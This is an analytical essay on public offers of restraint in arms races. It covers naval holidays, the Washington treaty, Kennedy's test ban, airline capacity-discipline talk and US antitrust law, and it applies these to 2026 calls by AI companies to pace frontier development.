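Winston Churchill publicly admitted that Britain was in a naval race with Germany and offered a way to stop it (Maurer, 2014). He had become First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the British navy, in 1911, when the two countries were competing to build capital ships, the largest warships. On 18 March 1912, he told Parliament that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. But if Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. He said the two countries could take a "holiday" from building "without diplomatic negotiation, without any bargaining".

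He repeated the offer in Parliament in March 1913, calling the race an "evil and insensate folly" (The Spectator, 1913). He made it again in Manchester that October, proposing that Britain drop four ships if Germany dropped two. He calculated that this would save Britain £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million.

Germany never accepted. Kaiser Wilhelm answered the first offer with a polite message that such a holiday "would only be possible between allies", and his government gave no official reply. In 1913 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that he had received no formal proposal. Meanwhile, his government privately told the British foreign secretary that it did not want the idea raised in public again. In February 1914 the navy secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, said he had only read about the offer in the newspapers, and that Germany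 would reject a formal one too.

The terms help explain the refusals. A holiday would have preserved Britain's lead, which Germany was building ships to reduce. Germany also wanted a political understanding with Britain before it would discuss limits. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* concludes that their arms-control talks "never stood a chance of succeeding", because neither would sign an agreement to its own disadvantage. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* says researchers now see this race more as a calculated contest between a weaker challenger and a stronger defender than as a product of fear and misunderstanding. On that reading, Tirpitz and the Kaiser were close to being committed racers, and no wording would have persuaded them.

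Churchill was also a poor messenger. Less than six weeks before his first offer, Churchill (1912) had told an audience in Glasgow that British naval power was "essentially defensive", while Germany's navy was more of a luxury. Some German officials thought he was a bully, and their government treated his offers as political warfare.

Churchill's Liberal Party disliked naval spending, and an offer to Germany reassured its members that he had tried to avoid it. Lord Esher, an influential adviser on defence, thought Churchill was "playing to the radical gallery". The British ambassador in Berlin wrote in his diary that the Germans disliked the offer because they couldn't easily accept it, and Britain could later blame them for refusing. In May 1914 Churchill admitted to colleagues that he didn't expect an agreement. An offer that helps the person making it even if the rival refuses is weak evidence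 that the person wants to hold back, though Maurer thinks Churchill sincerely hoped to stop the race.

Some Germans had reasons to welcome the offers. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, became the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and German treasury officials wanted savings. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that the burden on taxpayers and the general wish for an understanding with Britain would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". Star (Christchurch)'s *Naval Policy* (1912) relayed a Berlin newspaper's report that Tirpitz had stopped the chancellor and foreign minister from expressing their wish for such an understanding in that year's navy bill. So a foreign offer can give moderates an argument, just as a foreign vow to win can help hawks. But in Germany the Kaiser controlled the decision, and he consistently sided with Tirpitz over the moderates.

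The question of how to check compliance came up late. Churchill wanted to propose mutual inspections at a meeting with Tirpitz in the German port of Kiel in the summer of 1914, but the British prime minister and foreign secretary stopped him from going. When Britain entered the war that August, it had 45 modern capital ships built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

### Hughes names the ships

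Britain, Japan and the United States were all building or planning new capital ships when Hughes opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921. Delegates expected a speech of welcome, but he told them that "one program inevitably leads to another" and proposed a naval holiday of at least ten years. Up to this point, his speech was close to what Churchill had said.

Then he listed what each country should destroy. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships, including 15 new ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million. He also identified the ships Britain and Japan would scrap, many of them by name. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) reproduces an account by the historian George Herring, who put the total at 66 ships. One journalist wrote that Hughes had sunk more ships in 35 minutes than all the world's admirals had in centuries.

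Less than three months later, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives these limits on the total weight of the capital ships that each could eventually have:

| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
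| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had wanted 70% of the American limit. It accepted 60% in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a battleship on Hughes's list that it had built partly with money from schoolchildren. The United States could finish two ships, and Britain could build two. Otherwise, Hughes's plan for the largest ships changed fairly little during the bargaining.

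The treaty had no inspectors, but the battleships it limited were hard to hide. Each weighed some 30,000 tons and spent years in a shipyard. Each country had to tell the others when it began building a replacement and how large the ship would be. When a country scrapped a ship, it had to remove the guns, ammunition and other essential equipment within six months and finish the scrapping within 18.

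The main gap was that countries could still build as many smaller warships as they liked. Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the final treaty capped only the size of each of these ships, at 10,000 tons, and the size of its guns. Countries began to compete in cruisers instead, failed to agree on limits at Geneva in 1927, and closed much of the gap in London in 1930. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If it limited only the computing power used to train a model, for example, companies could put more effort into better algorithms or into running models for longer.

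Britain and Japan were also willing to listen to Hughes. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, another article by Maurer in The National Interest, describes how badly both countries needed relief. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took almost a third of national spending. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the Japanese programme, said of its expense, "I am at my wit's end."

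The slump had raised the cost of racing, c in the earlier payoff table, which makes a country more willing to hold back even when it doubts its rivals. The United States could best afford to continue, and President Warren Harding was ready to use that advantage. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist what he would say to the other powers if they refused: "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Churchill had also combined an offer with a threat, but Germany's leaders still thought racing was worth what they were spending.

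The agreement lasted about 15 years. Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In 1936 rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, who had welcomed the limits as prime minister and still opposed large increases in military spending. The treaty expired at the end of that year, and Japan then built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy. The treaty had worked while each country's leaders preferred it to a race.

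### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's test ban

Churchill and Hughes asked their rivals to act at the same time as they did. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that one side should go first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT, as a way out of the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. It works roughly like this:

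1. One side announces a small conciliatory step in public, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the rival to respond.
2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way that the rival can check.
3. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself and to retaliate.
4. If the rival responds, it takes a larger step. If the rival takes advantage, it resists that particular move and can reverse its own.

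Small steps limit how much a developer loses by trusting the wrong rival. In the stag hunt used earlier, a developer that holds back while its rival races gets −10 instead of −4, a loss of 6. If the loss shrinks in proportion, a step one-tenth as large loses only 0.6. But a committed racer can also benefit from taking small steps. If its cost of racing is 1, it gives up less than 1 by matching such a step, and gains 2 if this persuades its rival to stop racing. Small early steps can therefore start an exchange, but only larger ones reveal much about the other side.

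On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy gave a speech that looked like the first move in such a plan. In the speech, *American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963), he described a cycle in which "suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other" and new weapons led to counter-weapons. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not, and that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

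The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded five days later by halting production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 5 August, eight weeks after the speech, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article, and saw it as evidence that announced gestures can reduce tension and lead to negotiated agreements. In his account, the exchange slowed in the autumn and ended with Kennedy's assassination in November. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* argues that Etzioni missed further steps under President Lyndon Johnson. The two sides also made matching cuts to defence budgets, troops in central Europe,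 and the production of nuclear weapons material.

The first moves required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and missiles were already making bombers less important. An earlier testing pause, which both countries began in late 1958 without a treaty, had ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Kennedy himself said his declaration was no substitute for a binding agreement.

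The 1963 treaty banned the kinds of tests that each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. So they left underground testing legal, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty was a partial success because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't end the arms race.

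*Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) reports a laboratory experiment that tests Osgood's first step more cleanly than a single diplomatic episode can. In it, 48 people each played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against what was really a programmed partner. The partner cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After the tenth round, some participants received a handwritten note that meant "If you cooperate, I will." Others received an unconditional promise to cooperate, with the explanation that this was how both players would earn the most. The rest received no note.

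Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more. The difference was clearest in the last ten rounds, when the partner always cooperated and participants could most easily have exploited it. This is a problem for AI leaders, whose offers are nearly always conditional. However, the experiment was small, and the partner kept its promise. An unconditional promise from a company that then kept racing would probably be less effective. Participants also had only points to lose, so a company with much more at stake may be able to risk only a conditional promise.

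### McNamara explains the cycle and feeds it

Four years after Kennedy's speech, US defence secretary Robert McNamara explained the arms race even more clearly. He told newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967 that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's plans, whatever either intended. He said that a build-up by one side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014).

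In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" defence against ballistic missiles, which a press report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, priced at $5 billion. He said it was meant to stop a small Chinese attack in the 1970s, and warned that a "heavy" system would drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overcome it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he insisted that the decision did not make an agreement with Moscow "any less urgent or desirable".

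McNamara seems to have believed his own warning. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he had already argued privately that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" to an American missile defence by adding offensive weapons. But Time's *The Missing Card* reported that the government was under heavy pressure to build one because the Soviet Union was building its own around Moscow. A retired French general called the American system a "sop to the U.S. hawks" before the 1968 election. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, treats the speech as the most puzzling event in the affair and looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics to explain it.

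Soviet planners had good reason to pay more attention to the missile defence system than to McNamara's speech announcing it. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967) shows that American officials expected the "Chinese-oriented" defence to protect American nuclear missiles from a Soviet attack as well. Critics also expected pressure to expand the thin defence into a thick one. McNamara's diagnosis of the arms race was sincere and he appealed for talks, but he coupled both with a plan to build more weapons.

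Formal talks began in November 1969, and a treaty in 1972 restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, which they later cut to one. That was roughly what McNamara had wanted. It is hard to credit his speech, though, because one expert had told Time in 1967 that the missile-defence system would bring results by giving American negotiators leverage: "We were missing a card. This is it." If he was right, the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate because the United States was building that system.

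Others denied that the cycle worked as McNamara described. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Jimmy Carter, later said, "when we slow down, the Soviets build up." Some evidence supports him. The United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, while the Soviet Union went on to build about 1,500 by 1972. But from 1970 the United States was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each, so Soviet planners did not see it slowing down. Publicly admitting a race doesn't settle such an argument, because each side can accept that there is a race and still think the other would build anyway.

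### Declarations without numbers

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits every member, including the five leading nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on the "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed in the same treaty not to acquire them, and inspectors check their nuclear materials. Article VI does not set a deadline, specify a number of weapons or provide for inspections.

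The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986. Other countries have had little success in enforcing the promise. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later sued Britain for failing to meet this obligation. The court dismissed the case in 2016 because it found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began, so it did not decide whether Britain had kept its promise.

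In a more famous declaration, made in Geneva in November 1985, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that neither side would seek military superiority. The declaration set out a principle for ending the race but did not specify any weapons to give up, and the leaders' next summit, in 1986, broke down over missile defence. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Talks on these weapons had resumed eight months before the Geneva declaration, when Gorbachev had just come to power and had a struggling economy to repair.

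On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They repeated the 1985 declaration by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and reaffirmed their obligation under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. China continued to enlarge its arsenal.

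By 2026, governments' statements about arms races had outlasted most of the limits on weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban remained in force, and the declarations of 1985 and 2022 had no expiry date. But the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and the 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

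### Did the speeches cause anything?

| Statement | What came with it | Could rivals check it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague resolutions, 1899 and 1907 | A call for further study | There was nothing to check | The race continued |
| Churchill, 1912–13 | Five British ships for three German ones, later four for two | Largely, by watching shipyards | Germany refused |
| Hughes, 1921 | 30 American ships, if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs | Yes, for large ships | Limits until 1936, but a race in cruisers |
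| Kennedy, 1963 | A halt to atmospheric tests while others refrained | Yes, from a distance | A treaty in eight weeks, but more underground tests |
| McNamara, 1967 | A call for talks and a new missile defence | Yes, for large installations | Limits on defences in 1972, but more warheads |
| Article VI, 1968 | A promise to negotiate | Hardly, without dates or numbers | Warheads nearly doubled by 1986 |
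| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | A promise not to seek superiority | Not until the 1987 treaty | Both destroyed missiles |
| Five nuclear powers, 2022 | A promise to keep earlier commitments | No | War in Ukraine and the end of New START |

Specific offers that rivals could check have the better record here. But leaders are more likely to make specific offers when an agreement already looks possible, so the speech may only reflect a change that had another cause. People still quote Kennedy because a treaty followed, while Maurer calls Churchill's campaign "largely forgotten". A list of famous speeches will therefore also make speeches look more effective than they are.

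Churchill's failure at least shows that a clear, repeated, public offer is not enough. The best evidence about the successes is what each side expected just beforehand. The National Interest quotes Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator and one of the American delegates in 1921, who did "not for a moment believe" that Japan or Britain would accept the American plan. The British and Japanese delegates didn't know what Hughes was about to propose. So although the slump had made all three governments want an agreement, they had not already settled one in private. Hughes's speech gave them exact terms to start from while the world was watching and none of them wanted to be blamed for a failure. That probably sped up the agreement and may have deepened the cuts.

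The case that Kennedy's speech helped bring about the test ban is weaker. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The New York Review of Books attributed the ban to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and to Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the expense of the arms race. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the ban.

Khrushchev did change his position that summer, however. In August 1962 he had turned down a British and American offer of a ban that exempted underground tests. On 2 July 1963, three weeks after the speech, he said he would accept one. He later told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best by an American president since Franklin Roosevelt. But he had reason to flatter the other side after making a deal, and the missile crisis, which also fell between his refusal and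 his acceptance, could also explain the change. The speech may have helped him justify a compromise he already wanted, by letting him present it to his colleagues as a response to a change in the American attitude.

Rivals can also reach an agreement without a public admission at the decisive moment. In May 1971 the talks that produced the 1972 missile-defence treaty were stuck on whether to limit offensive weapons at the same time. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke the deadlock through a secret channel that even the official American negotiators did not know about. Both governments had publicly called for an end to the arms race for years, but they settled the terms in private and announced them afterwards.

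## What happens when competing firms call for restraint in public?

No law stopped Kissinger and Dobrynin from settling their terms in secret, but executives of competing American companies can go to prison for secretly agreeing to cut production. The executives have more freedom to talk about restraint in public, and the best evidence of the effects of such talk comes from the US airline industry.

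### How airlines talked about discipline

Executives of listed companies discuss results with investors and analysts on quarterly earnings calls, and rivals listen. In the 2000s and 2010s, executives of older full-service airlines such as Delta and United often used these calls to praise "capacity discipline", which meant limiting new seats. This tends to raise fares.

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether publicly talking about "capacity discipline" helped airlines coordinate limits on capacity. They searched transcripts for the phrase and for statements of the same idea, such as a promise to keep capacity in line with demand. They then identified the routes with at least two legacy carriers where all of those carriers had recently talked this way.

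Suppose Delta and United both talk about discipline one quarter and American doesn't. Routes served only by Delta and United then count as routes where every airline talked, but routes where Delta competes with American don't. The researchers could therefore compare routes flown by the same airline at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that hits all of an airline's routes at once, such as a recession or a rise in fuel prices.

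When all the legacy carriers on a route had talked about discipline, they offered 2.02% fewer seats, or about 200 fewer on a route with 10,000 seats a month.

Aryal and colleagues found a reduction in seats only when the legacy carriers on a route talked at the same time. If each airline had only been telling investors about cuts it would have made anyway, it should have cut seats whether or not its rivals had spoken.

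The study makes pure coincidence harder to believe, but it can't prove an illegal agreement. Airlines choose when to talk, so if Delta and United both expected weak demand on the routes they shared, both might mention discipline and then cut those routes without either influencing the other. After passengers sued four airlines in 2015, Delta and United maintained that they had acted independently, while American and Southwest settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing.

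### From seats to AI models

As with the airlines, a few large firms dominate frontier AI, they deal with each other year after year, and their executives often speak in public. "Capacity discipline" was a vague phrase with no number attached, yet the airlines seem to have understood it, probably because they had repeated it for years. "Pacing" could acquire a settled meaning in the same way.

Less encouragingly, every legacy carrier had to speak, so a single silent frontier company might be enough to stop the others from slowing down. But the researchers did not require low-cost airlines to join in, so restraint among the main rivals may not need every competitor's agreement.

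The biggest difference between airlines and AI companies is how much rivals can see. Airlines publish their schedules, so rivals soon notice when a carrier adds flights, whereas an AI company can train a powerful model without telling anyone. The difference is one of degree, since Aryal and colleagues treat airlines' monitoring of each other as private and noisy too. Talk can even be most useful when monitoring is poor, as the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 with a model of firms that can't see one another's prices or sales. If all the firms keep to the agreed price, their sales rise and fall together, so they can compare sales reports and become suspicious when the numbers stop matching. Nobody has identified an equivalent check for AI companies, whose progress can differ for many innocent reasons.

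An airline that cuts seats along with its rivals can charge more within months, and it can restore the seats if a rival cheats. An AI developer that slows down gets a lower risk of disaster, which is a less certain benefit, and may never recover a lost lead. A 2% cut in seats is also a much smaller sacrifice than the slowdown AI leaders have discussed. So the study is good evidence that public talk can support modest restraint, but weak evidence that it could support a long pause.

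### When an offer breaks the law

The airlines' passengers sued because restraint that suits competitors often harms their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", whatever the motive. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development might be too.

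A good motive may not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that their risks are far larger and fall mostly on people who never bought the product, and Felstead thinks a court might listen. But few company lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question when losing means paying triple damages.

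An offer can also be illegal when nobody accepts it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an "invitation to collude" under a separate law on unfair competition. In plain terms, it looks for:

- a message that reaches a competitor, whether in private or in public
- a proposal that would be illegal if the competitor accepted it
- no legitimate business reason for sending the message, such as telling investors something they need to know.

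The FTC applied this to an earnings call in its case against Valassis, which it settled in 2006. Valassis and News America, the two main publishers of the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers, were in a price war. On the 2004 call, Valassis's chief executive said the company would stop trying to win back market share and would quote higher prices to News America's customers. The executive added that the price war would resume if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers.

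The FTC's 2010 case against the truck rental company U-Haul was similar. According to the commission, U-Haul's chief executive told managers to let its rival Budget know that U-Haul had raised its prices, then indicated on an earnings call that U-Haul would keep them up for a while to give Budget time to follow. The companies charged in both cases settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the FTC's theory. Both cases also concerned prices, but the theory should cover output too, since agreements to restrict either are usually illegal per se.

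The Valassis executive said, in effect, that the company would hold back if its rival did and go back to competing if it didn't. A company in an AI race could offer restraint on the same terms.

### Asking for a law

Competitors have much more freedom when they address the government. Since a 1961 case about railways lobbying against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The protection doesn't extend to an agreement to act in the meantime. In 1990 the court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Their boycott was illegal even though its aim was new legislation. By the same logic, AI companies may jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, but they run a serious antitrust risk if they agree to slow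 down until Congress passes a limit.

| What an AI developer does | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Slows down alone | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Asks for a law, alone or with rivals | Generally protected |
| Says it will slow down if its rivals do | Possibly an invitation to collude |
| Signs its own contract with an evaluator that rivals also use and that can trigger pauses | Uncertain |
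| Agrees with rivals to slow down | Serious risk, and perhaps illegal per se |
| Slows down because a statute requires it | Little risk |

The fourth row comes from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety conditions. Felstead considers separate contracts with an auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

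He also points out that clear commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to last, but are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to replace a precise offer with a vague description of the problem. Rivals should be careful about treating that vagueness as insincerity, although a company determined to race can also use legal advice as an excuse.

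### September 2026

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate it together, which is what antitrust lawyers worry about most, and let third parties verify it. The sponsors said the framework wasn't meant to replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

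Their statement doesn't mention antitrust, and it gives the companies no legal protection. In 1940, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had tacitly approved the scheme, but the Supreme Court held that such approval would not have made it legal. State attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, so a company that accepted the legislators' invitation could in principle be sued by one of the same three states.

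Amodei was more cautious nine days later. Anthropic immediately adopted the part of his plan that gave outside evaluators continuing access to the company, which needed no agreement from anyone. He described some forms of coordination between companies as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This exchange was probably among the legally safest available, because letting in an evaluator doesn't reduce output. Anthropic's conditional offer of a pause in June is closer to an invitation to collude, but unlike the Valassis call, it had a stated safety purpose and no definite terms.

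The four subscribers who sued on 18 September alleged a completed agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They take Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

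Companies can publicly share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to begin with facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Stan reports that three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This may be the most useful fact for the subscribers, but the work could be legal, for example if it was limited to safety research. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that they got worse products as a result of an agreement, so the companies could argue that their public support for slowing down did not slow development.

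### Warnings but no waiver

American officials have been unsympathetic. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These warnings about an exemption don't settle whether any particular form of cooperation is illegal. Another senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding.

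Congress has come closer to helping. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But when the subscribers sued in September, they could point out that Congress had enacted no such exemption.

On 16 September, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the European Commission president supported slowing AI development. But the Commission's antitrust chief argued the same month that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. EU competition law can also apply to public announcements. In 2016, fourteen container shipping companies agreed to change how they announced price increases, after the Commission raised concerns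 that the announcements let them coordinate. Constantin writes that Europe has "nobody to ask" for a waiver, because companies there generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. However, the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Most lawyers in this debate oppose a broad antitrust exemption, but they disagree about how much the existing law prevents. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. According to an article in Just Security, a researcher who finds a security flaw that affects other companies' models may need to warn them quickly, but the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. Both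 can be right, since company lawyers may refuse to approve cooperation that a court would allow.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most rejected an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack the expertise and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may forbid it. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, and another preferred regulation, arguing that the developers' own incentives had failed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

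The panel most favoured the business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reassure them about one enforcer, but it would not stop states or customers from suing. The department and the FTC have also been seeking views since February on how to treat collaborations between competitors, and Felstead hopes any new guidelines will specify when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason.

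He thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies that stop at a danger threshold set by law are obeying the law rather than conspiring. A narrow exemption would leave more to the companies, but unlike guidance, it could let them make enforceable agreements. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so a developer that kept an illegal promise to slow down could not sue a rival that broke it. If Congress made the agreement legal, the companies could sign an ordinary contract with penalties for racing.

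## What have AI developers' admissions changed so far?

Courts generally won't enforce one AI company's promise to another to slow down, so the best check on developers' statements about racing is their later actions.

### Promises and warnings before 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. As an example of "close", it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and how close it is, and it has gone on competing.

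In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, that July. A conditional racer might sign and then start a company after seeing that nobody else would stop, but so might a committed racer who was behind, because a pause by the leaders would have helped a newcomer catch up.

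Amodei said in September 2026 that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention a race. Two months later, seven companies, including theirs, gave the White House voluntary commitments on matters such as security testing, but none promised to slow down.

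The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed. The heads of the leading AI companies did not, so they learned nothing new from the list about whether the others would hold back.

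### What the companies' staff asked for

The statements of 2026 came from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the company reported that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. It argued that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing this process. The same month, Anthropic called for a joint, verifiable pause.

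*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its one request was for US support for international work on pacing tools. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or offer to do so themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

Support varied a good deal between companies. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of 28 July, using LinkedIn for the number of employees:

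| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough and understate support among the people who matter most to a company's research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz also noted a substantial number of names from Meta. The only company he found conspicuously missing was SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, and a conditional racer would notice that absence.

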